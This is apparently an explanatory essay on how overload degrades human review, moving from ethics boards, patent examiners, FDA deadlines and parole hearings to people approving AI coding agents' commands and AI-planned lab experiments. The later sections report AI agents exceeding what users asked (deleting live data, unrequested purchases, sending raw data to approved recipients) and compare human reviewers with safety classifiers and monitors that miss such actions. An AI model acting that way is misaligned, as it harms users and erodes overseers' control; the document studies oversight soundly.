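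Meanwhile, the share of investigational drug studies overseen by independent boards rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021, and mergers reduced the number of these boards. This concentration could improve reviews if large boards can afford better staff and more specialists, but it also means one careless board can do more damage.

By December 2025 the response was mixed, according to GAO's update on its recommendations. FDA calculated that inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times the current number. Independent boards had reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but received less than 5 percent of the agency's inspections, so FDA planned to inspect each of them at least once every five years. OHRP said that staff cuts were slowing its work. The two agencies had also consulted experts about how to measure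 whether boards protect people, but HHS had not adopted any new measure. GAO's suggested options included seeded tests like the fictitious device.

### The complaint that boards are too slow

Researchers often complain of the opposite, that boards take too long and scrutinize low-risk studies too closely. Good evidence supports the complaint about delay. In 1998, boards at academic health centres rarely finished an initial review within a month, while independent boards often took little more than a week. *A Time for Reform* warned that companies shopped around for boards, which put pressure on the slower ones.

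Workload is one cause of the delays. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* followed 807 protocols through 15 committees. The administrative part of the review took longer where each staff member had more protocols to handle. Three of the committees took a median of 57 days to review a study, compared with 28.5 days for the other twelve. The study didn't measure the quality of the reviews, so it can't show whether the slower committees caught more hazards or just left files waiting longer.

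Delays can grow quickly when volume rises. *Ethical, regulatory, and practical barriers to COVID-19 research* quotes a board respondent who reported about 30 percent more protocols during the pandemic, no extra staff, and twice the usual turnaround time for minimal-risk studies. In the simplest queueing model, a 30 percent increase doubles the average time to a decision for a board that had been using about 63 percent of its capacity, because use rises to 81 percent and spare capacity halves. This is one person's account from an unusual year, and the board probably had other troubles too, but it suggests that the board let its queue lengthen instead of rushing every review. A board that insists on clearing its agenda at each meeting would be more likely to rush.

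Researchers have studied the delay and paperwork of ethics review more than whether it protects people, which is much harder to measure. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers on ethics review. Of these, 147 assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

The two complaints are compatible, because a board can spend too much time on safe studies and too little on dangerous ones. Suppose a board has 100 hours to review 100 studies, 80 of them low-risk, and gives each an hour. If it cut the low-risk reviews to half an hour, it could spend three hours on each of the other 20. Brown made a similar argument in 1998 and recommended that the government drop or relax some procedural requirements, including full annual reviews. The government has since moved some way in this direction, by widening the range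 of studies eligible for expedited review in 1998 and by exempting more types of research from board review in a later revision of the Common Rule.

The saving depends on sorting studies correctly. Coast also had a way to sort studies, but its members believed that FDA had cleared the fictitious device, so they recorded in their minutes that no risk assessment was required.

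## Does less time per case cause worse decisions?

At plants and review boards, the effects of too little time are hard to separate from those of weak management or poor training. A better test would give the same reviewers similar cases and change only the time allowed. The US Patent and Trademark Office unintentionally comes close to running this test, because it gives examiners less time per application whenever it promotes them.

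### Patent examiners

A patent examiner reads an application, searches earlier patents and publications, and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious, which takes 19 hours on average. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed about 9,000 examiners through nearly 1.2 million decisions and compared each examiner's record before and after promotion.

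| Pay grade | Hours allowed (compound tools) | Hours allowed (artificial intelligence) | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| GS-13, can sign some letters alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

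Overall, the office granted 68 percent of applications, so a change of 10 or 20 points is large.

Each examiner is compared with their own earlier record, so the rise can't come from the office promoting people who were lenient all along. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners weren't simply getting better inventions. Senior examiners had more experience, but examiners spend different lengths of time at each grade, which let Frakes and Wasserman estimate the effect of experience separately. After accounting for experience, they found that grant rates rose about 10 points from GS-7 to GS-14. Grant rates also jumped at each promotion and eventually fell if the examiner stayed long enough at the same grade. If examiners became laxer because of age or higher pay, the rate should have kept rising between promotions.

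The higher grant rate could mean that junior examiners were refusing good inventions. To check, Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. Both foreign offices allowed 44 percent of these inventions. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted at GS-14 than for those granted at GS-7. Since examiners grant more patents at GS-14 and the foreign offices allow a smaller share of them, the extra patents must be worse on average than the rest.

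A rough calculation suggests that the extra patents granted by hurried examiners were much worse. Suppose an examiner with plenty of time grants 60 of 100 applications, and 49 percent of those, or about 29, would also pass in Europe and Japan. A hurried examiner grants 70, of which 42 percent, also about 29, would pass, so almost none of the ten extra patents would pass abroad. The starting figures are made up, and the 7-point fall in the share that would pass is uncertain by about 4 points either way. If the true fall was 3 points, about three of the ten would pass.

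The main objection is that promotion also changes supervision. A GS-14 examiner can sign off every decision alone, so senior examiners may be less careful because nobody is checking. But grants also rose after earlier promotions, when the formal rules on supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman point out that examiners mainly cut back on rejections for obviousness, which take the longest because they require combining several earlier documents. That fits a shortage of time, but a lazy examiner would also drop the most laborious work. The later fall in grant rates is more convincing, because supervision could explain it only if supervisors relaxed their checks suddenly at each promotion and then slowly tightened them again.

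Hurried examiners seem to err mainly towards granting. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where academics discuss new legal research, applicants refused by hurried examiners were no more likely to appeal. The law helps explain the lean towards granting, because it presumes that an application deserves a patent. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse must grant it. Examiners need to give hardly any explanation for a grant, but they must justify a refusal with a written argument, which the applicant can then dispute.

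Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every patent examiner had as much time per application as those at grade GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. This is the best evidence here that less time per case makes decisions worse, and it concerns trained specialists who spend hours on each file.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications within a set time. The limit is six months for priority drugs. For other drugs, it was 12 months at first and later ten. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. They counted a drug as having a problem if it left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed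 warning, the most serious kind on a drug label.

FDA officials found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published a correction that July. He admitted omitting four or five boxed warnings but said the agency had missed many too, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The FDA also released its own count of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 226 others.

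| Source and outcome | Near the deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, original: either problem | 14% | 3% |
| Carpenter, corrected: either problem | 15% | 5% |
| FDA: withdrawn for safety | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| FDA: new boxed warning | 11.4% | 8.4% |

Neither of the FDA's differences was statistically significant. But only 11 of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons, so a comparison this small could easily miss a real doubling of the risk.

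The two sides' figures are closer than they look in the table. Some drugs appear on both of the FDA's lists. If each drug is counted once, 13 of the 88 deadline drugs (15 percent) and 23 of the 226 others (10 percent) had problems. Carpenter's corrected figure for the deadline drugs is also 15 percent, so most of the dispute is about whether 5 or 10 percent of the other drugs had problems.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They show convincingly that deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Approvals showed no such peak before 1992. When the limit for standard drugs moved from 12 months to ten, the peak in their approvals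 moved with it.

Their evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a new boxed warning and about seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Neither side was neutral, since Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA and Carpenter had a published finding to defend.

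Drugs were not randomly assigned to the deadline group. By the FDA's definition, that group contains only drugs approved on the first attempt, while the comparison group includes drugs the agency had sent back once or twice. Those drugs got more scrutiny, but they may also have differed in other ways.

It is also unclear why a deadline should lead to approvals, since the FDA can meet it by refusing a drug. Carpenter and colleagues note that a refusal often just sends the work back to the company. They studied only approved drugs, so they can't tell whether refusals also become more common just before deadlines. If they do, deadlines may make reviewers decide faster without making them more likely to approve.

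Later research found a similar pattern around unofficial deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) report in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug approvals surge worldwide in December, at month-ends and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, an FDA spokesperson answered that before the 1992 law nearly 40 percent of approvals came in December, and that they have been more evenly spread since. A more even spread may make the problem smaller in the United States, but it doesn't explain why the drugs approved in December did worse.

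Rushed drug approvals probably led to some additional safety problems, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even if the effect is real, the deadlines weren't necessarily a mistake, because some patients benefited from getting new drugs sooner. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

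### Reminders in medical records

Doctors make much faster decisions when responding to software alerts, such as a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine or a warning that two drugs interact. They can accept the advice or override it. People often blame overrides on "alert fatigue", a term that could mean several things. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate these meanings using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

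If general workload lowers acceptance, clinicians who see more patients should accept fewer reminders. If clutter lowers it, acceptance should be lower among clinicians who get more reminders per visit, or more repeats of the same reminder for the same patient. If clinicians become desensitised, responding less to a reminder the longer they have been seeing it, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall.

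The results mostly fit the clutter explanation. Clinicians typically accepted about 19 percent of reminders. In relative terms, acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per visit, which would take it from 19 percent to about 13, and 10 percent lower for each five-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits per year made no detectable difference. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of six new reminders, the one for the flu vaccine, which patients are more likely to have had elsewhere by late in the season.

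These results don't exclude the other explanations. Visits per year are a poor measure of time pressure, because a part-time doctor with few visits may be just as rushed during each one. Six reminders are also too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

A bigger problem with the 30 percent figure is that most of the effect could come from worse reminders instead of worse attention. The clinicians received about 3.2 reminders per visit. If the software added one useless reminder to each visit and they sensibly rejected it, their acceptance rate would fall by 24 percent, even if they read everything as carefully as before. Ancker and colleagues had over a million reminders and couldn't check which overrides were mistakes.

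A smaller study they cite did check whether doctors were wrong to override drug warnings, by having experts review patients' records. The only factor linked to wrong overrides was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time. This is better evidence that clutter causes errors, although it is still a correlation.

Newer research also finds that clutter is a problem but does little to establish cause. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from monitoring devices. The effects were mainly negative in 30 of them, and in some hospitals nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) blamed time pressure, too much information and badly timed alerts. One described quickly dismissing an alert about resuscitation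 because it appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose, a case where more time might not have helped.

### Parole hearings

In the best-known study of tired decision-makers, judges became more likely to say no as each session went on. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The judges took two meal breaks a day. They ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time at the start of the day and after each break, but this fell to nearly zero by the end of each session.

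Danziger and colleagues suggested that judges who had made many decisions in a row fell back on the easier one, leaving the prisoner in prison. Refusals took about five minutes on average and favourable rulings about seven, and the written decisions for refusals were shorter.

The fall is not strong evidence of fatigue, because the cases didn't come up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. Those prisoners won about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with lawyers. A session that began with represented prisoners and ended with unrepresented ones would show a fall even if the judges never got tired.

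That difference alone can't turn 65 percent into zero, and Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. But Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to show that favourable rulings would also fall towards the end of a session if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break, because favourable rulings take longer. Some fatigue effect is still plausible, but the original figures almost certainly exaggerate it.

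The study is more useful as a reminder that the easy answer isn't always approval. A manager who looked only for a rising approval rate would have missed any fatigue these judges had.

### Software change boards

Many companies have a change advisory board that approves software changes before release. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group now at Google, surveys people who build and run software about their practices and results. Forsgren, Humble and Kim used these surveys in *Accelerate* (2018) and reported that teams needing approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a board, took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered more slowly from failures. These teams' changes failed about as often as those of other teams. DORA's 2019 report also found no evidence that formal outside approval was linked to fewer failures.

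If approval doesn't reduce failures, that may be because a board with a long agenda can't learn enough about each change to spot its problems. But the surveys didn't measure how long boards spent on each change, so they don't test that explanation.

They also don't show that the boards were useless. These are correlations between people's answers, and companies with fragile systems may be more likely to set up a board. Suppose 15 percent of changes would fail at such a company without a board, compared with 10 percent elsewhere. A board that prevented a third of those failures would lower the rate to 10 percent, and a survey would find no difference. A failure rate also doesn't measure severity, so a board that prevented one disastrous outage a year might hardly affect it.

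The finding about speed is easier to believe, since waiting for a board takes time. Slow approval can also create risk if engineers save up small changes and release them together, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a failure.

### Which answer is cheapest

These cases fit a general principle that overload pushes reviewers towards the decision that takes the least effort. For a patent examiner, that is granting the patent. A doctor can dismiss a reminder with a click, and the judges could refuse parole with a shorter ruling.

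A simple model shows what determines the cheapest answer. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is unsafe, and $q$ the chance that approving an unsafe request leads to harm that someone traces back to the reviewer. Let $H$ be what that would cost the reviewer, and $C$ the cost of refusing, including the time it takes to write down reasons and argue with the applicant. A reviewer who considers only these costs will refuse when

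$$p\,q\,H > C$$

With enough time, the reviewer can work out $p$ for each request and refuse the dangerous ones. Otherwise, they know only the average across requests, so they treat every request the same way. Suppose 3 percent of requests are unsafe, a refusal leads to three hours of argument, and being blamed for an accident would be as bad as losing 1,000 hours. If 5 percent of unsafe approvals end in blame, the expected loss from approving a request is 1.5 hours, less than the three hours lost by refusing, so the reviewer approves everything. If 20 percent end in blame, the expected loss is six hours, so the reviewer refuses everything.

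Real reviewers also care about safety for its own sake, and few have this little information. But the model explains why it matters who complains. A patent applicant will contest a refusal, while the businesses that a bad patent would harm may not know that the application exists. A prisoner has little power to make trouble for a judge, but newspapers may report the judge's decision if a released prisoner commits a serious crime.

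Delays and refusals also tend to draw complaints sooner than bad approvals do. Carpenter and colleagues point out that everyone can see when the FDA misses a deadline, and the agency may soon lose money for staff, while the consequences of a poor approval are uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear. Similarly, at a chemical plant, an engineer whose change is refused will probably object that day, but the reboiler at Williams exploded 12 years after managers approved its valves.

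Rules can further favor approval. In expedited ethics review, for example, one member can approve a study but only the full board can refuse it. Programmers who approve an AI agent's commands are usually reviewing work they asked for themselves, so each refusal delays their own project.

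## Do people catch dangerous actions when an AI agent asks for approval many times?

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on the user's computer. Many ask the user for permission before running a command that could do damage. A long task can produce dozens of these requests, and people often answer them in seconds. Researchers can insert a dangerous command among the harmless ones and directly measure how often people catch it.

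### One dangerous command per session

The largest test of this kind appears in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Anthropic's post about its coding agent. Anthropic compared people with a classifier, an AI model that reads each proposed command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran. This was a seeded test, like GAO's test with a fictitious medical device, but with 1,053 reviewers instead of three.

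The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier stopped 937 (89 percent). With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is only about two points either way. Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

### Would people and the classifier do better together?

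Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. That is 76 percentage points more than the testers alone and 0.6 points more than the classifier alone.

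The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so those commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

A second reviewer is useful here only if they can catch what the classifier misses. Someone who stopped half of those 116 commands would have raised the total to 94.5 percent. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than an employee wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. A user who asked the agent to tidy up some code knows whether that included deleting the old version. A tester working on an assigned task knows much less about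 what the request was meant to allow, so the figure of 6 may understate what a project's owner would add.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the study in a post announcing that the classifier would be on by default. The post doesn't say who wrote the dangerous commands. If the company chose the kinds of command it built the classifier to block, the 89 percent figure is too high. As a rough check, the classifier caught 83 percent of the 52 real cases in the earlier test. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 91 percent, so 89 is plausible. The choice of commands is less likely to have lowered the rate for people, since they should also find clearly dangerous commands the easiest to catch.

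The 13.6 percent could be too low or too high for ordinary users. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less reason to read each prompt than a developer whose own files were at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Dangerous commands are also probably much rarer in real work than one per session, which should make people less likely to catch them.

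Review fatigue could explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, but the two figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Even if it did, testers who click quickly get through more prompts in an hour than testers who read them, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have contained more careless people from the start. The late commands don't seem to have been harder, because the classifier did equally well on them.

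If the fall is real, some of it may come from testers learning that dangerous commands are rare rather than from tiredness, as with Mackworth's clock test. Giving some testers a break after 50 prompts would help separate the two causes.

### Approvals in ordinary use

People using Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic; the earlier account gave 93 percent. Anthropic says this suggests that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approves about 99 percent of requests but is not a rubber stamp, since it refused 90 percent of the test cases in which an agent had overstepped.

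Users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts, and in the seeded test, testers late in a session refused about 5 percent of dangerous commands. If those testers also refused about 3 percent of safe commands, a command's content made very little difference to their decision, which is close to rubber-stamping. But the 3 percent comes from different people doing different work, and the post doesn't give the testers' refusal rate for safe commands.

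Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans, which describe a whole job before the agent starts. Users reject 39 percent of plans. They may read plans more carefully than prompts, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design. A plan also contains more to object to. If users had a 3 percent chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39 percent of 16-step plans ($1 - 0.97^{16} = 0.39$) without examining any step more carefully than they examine a prompt. The higher rejection rate for plans is therefore weak evidence that people are better at catching danger in them.

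Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62 percent had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some shell commands automatically, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Most of these people had real projects at stake, which suggests that having nothing at stake doesn't fully explain the testers' results. Some users may have good reasons to turn prompts off, for example if the agent is working on a disposable copy of the code.

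*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. People report accidents, not uneventful sessions, so these counts can't show how risky automatic approval is.

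People who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

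That is a fair reading of how people work, but it is weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. When Anthropic sorted the reasons people interrupted agents, the most common were to supply missing information or corrections (32 percent) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Interrupting also comes too late if a command has already permanently deleted something.

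### Harm in flagged sessions

For its August post, Anthropic also looked for harm in real work. It had an AI model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A grade of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of sessions using the classifier.

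These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose serious harm occurs in 63 of every 100,000 sessions in both modes, and the systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 2,625 of every 100,000 automated ones, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though the two modes are equally safe.

Users also choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. For *Running auto mode in production*, a marketing piece for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers who like the classifier. One engineer still checks each action by hand when the agent works on live infrastructure, and another does so when it reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review them well. Anthropic found a gap at every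 severity level it tested, which makes it less likely that live infrastructure explains the whole gap, but an observational comparison like this is much weaker evidence than the seeded test.

Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The earlier account said more bluntly that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" in such cases. Anthropic found that people caught one dangerous command in seven, but someone who switches to manual approval for one risky job sees fewer prompts, knows the system and has a strong reason to read them. The tester study didn't measure how well such a person does.

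### Studies in which people did better

Two smaller studies, neither by a company that sells an agent, found much higher detection rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones and allowed 94 percent of the necessary ones.

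Some of the excessive actions weren't dangerous. Among these 34 people, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Their decisions depended on what the assistant asked to do, so they weren't rubber-stamping.

Fewer prompts didn't improve detection in this study. For another group, a model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions and left people to decide the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones. People in this group spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, but blocked only 54 percent of the excessive actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so cutting 200 prompts to 100 might still help.

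A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 percent of the excessive actions. For most categories they chose "ask me each time", and when the assistant asked about an excessive action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, but Yan couldn't determine the reason.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that can look harmless in isolation. For example, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays:

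| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

The extra evidence probably helped people recognise danger, rather than only making them readier to object. People who saw more evidence did refuse more safe requests. But in the textbook model of signal detection, someone with the first group's ability who refused 14 percent of safe requests would stop about 57 percent of unsafe ones, and the last group stopped 76 percent. It is uncertain whether organising the evidence helps more than just supplying it, because each display had only 20 users and the difference between the last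 two could be chance. The better decisions also took 17 seconds longer per prompt, which would add 28 minutes a day at 100 prompts.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the conditions were so different.

| Study | Unsafe requests shown to each person | Unsafe requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 14% |
| Yan, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
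| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People caught a far larger share of unsafe requests where those requests were common, as the low-prevalence effect would predict. But participants in the two smaller studies only had to supervise, while Anthropic's testers were also trying to finish a coding task. Either difference could explain much of the gap. An experiment that kept the coding task and changed only the number of dangerous commands would show how much rarity matters.

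People also do badly at catching dangerous actions when no prompt points them to a risky step. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, and only 8.6 percent noticed anything wrong.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, about 48 percent said they read the prompts carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

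However, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If they do, a developer could skim most prompts and still catch most of the dangerous ones, much as Bartolucci and Vivo's model recommends. Anthropic's result gives reason to doubt that they do, since 86 percent of testers approved the swapped commands even though they were clearly dangerous. People may believe they would notice a dangerous command because they don't remember the ones they missed.

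Carefully reviewing an agent's code doesn't seem to make developers careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61 percent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

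The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more approval without close review than the others for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents also approved more without close review. This link remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages are doubtful. Even so, the answers don't support the idea that people will review carefully just because they know the risks.

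### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Reviewing code is slower than approving commands, and it leaves better records. When an agent finishes a change to a shared project, it submits a pull request, and a person approves it, comments on it or asks for changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests in 2025. They divided each person's reviews into ten consecutive stages.

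| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues think habituation best explains this, meaning that reviewers put in less effort as they got used to agents' code. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. In January 2025 they approved agents' requests less often than people's, but by June they approved them about ten points more often. The typical size of agents' requests didn't change, so the later ones probably weren't much simpler.

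But agents also improved during 2025, and better code would explain every row of the table. It would deserve more approvals and fewer requests for changes, and reviewers would have less to comment on, so the drop in comments isn't good evidence of lower effort. Yu and colleagues found that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience with agents than to the date, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study didn't measure the code's quality.

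The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Most of that time is probably waiting, so the increase would fit a growing backlog. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 percent of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce.

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions of developers working with AI coding assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw at once that any user could edit another user's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns, and it named one the developer hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't check for security or were satisfied with code that still had security holes. They weren't working through a long queue, so volume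 can't be the main reason they missed these problems.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) examined changes to 1,000 popular software projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to known vulnerabilities. It found that people often screen AI-written code for security problems, and that defects from AI last longer and spread to more files where review is shallow. Projects with shallow review may also be slow to fix bugs for other reasons, such as having too few maintainers.

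## What does this predict for human sign-off on AI-planned experiments?

AI systems now design laboratory experiments, and robots can run more of them in a week than a person could carefully review. Whoever signs off on these experiments is in much the same position as a developer approving an agent's commands, except that a mistake could start a fire or release something toxic. The AI-run laboratories described below reported how well their experiments worked, but not how often a reviewer stopped a dangerous one. Any prediction therefore has to be based on detection rates from other fields.

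### 36,000 reactions in six months

In 2025 OpenAI connected its model GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston, an automated laboratory that customers control through software. The goal was to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply by mixing cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without living cells. GPT-5 decided what went into each mixture. Robots put the mixtures into plates of 384 small wells, usually left them to react for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

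*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) reports 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds, and more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures for the whole six-month project. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes the larger totals to the six rounds. By the end, the protein cost 40 percent less to make than with the best published method.

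Before each plate ran, a program checked that the layout and controls were right, that the laboratory stocked the ingredients and that their volumes were within set limits. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail these checks. In three rounds, another language model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs that passed. Two rounds used no scoring, and in the last, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against criteria that experts had written. Smith and colleagues don't describe anyone reading and signing off on each plate.

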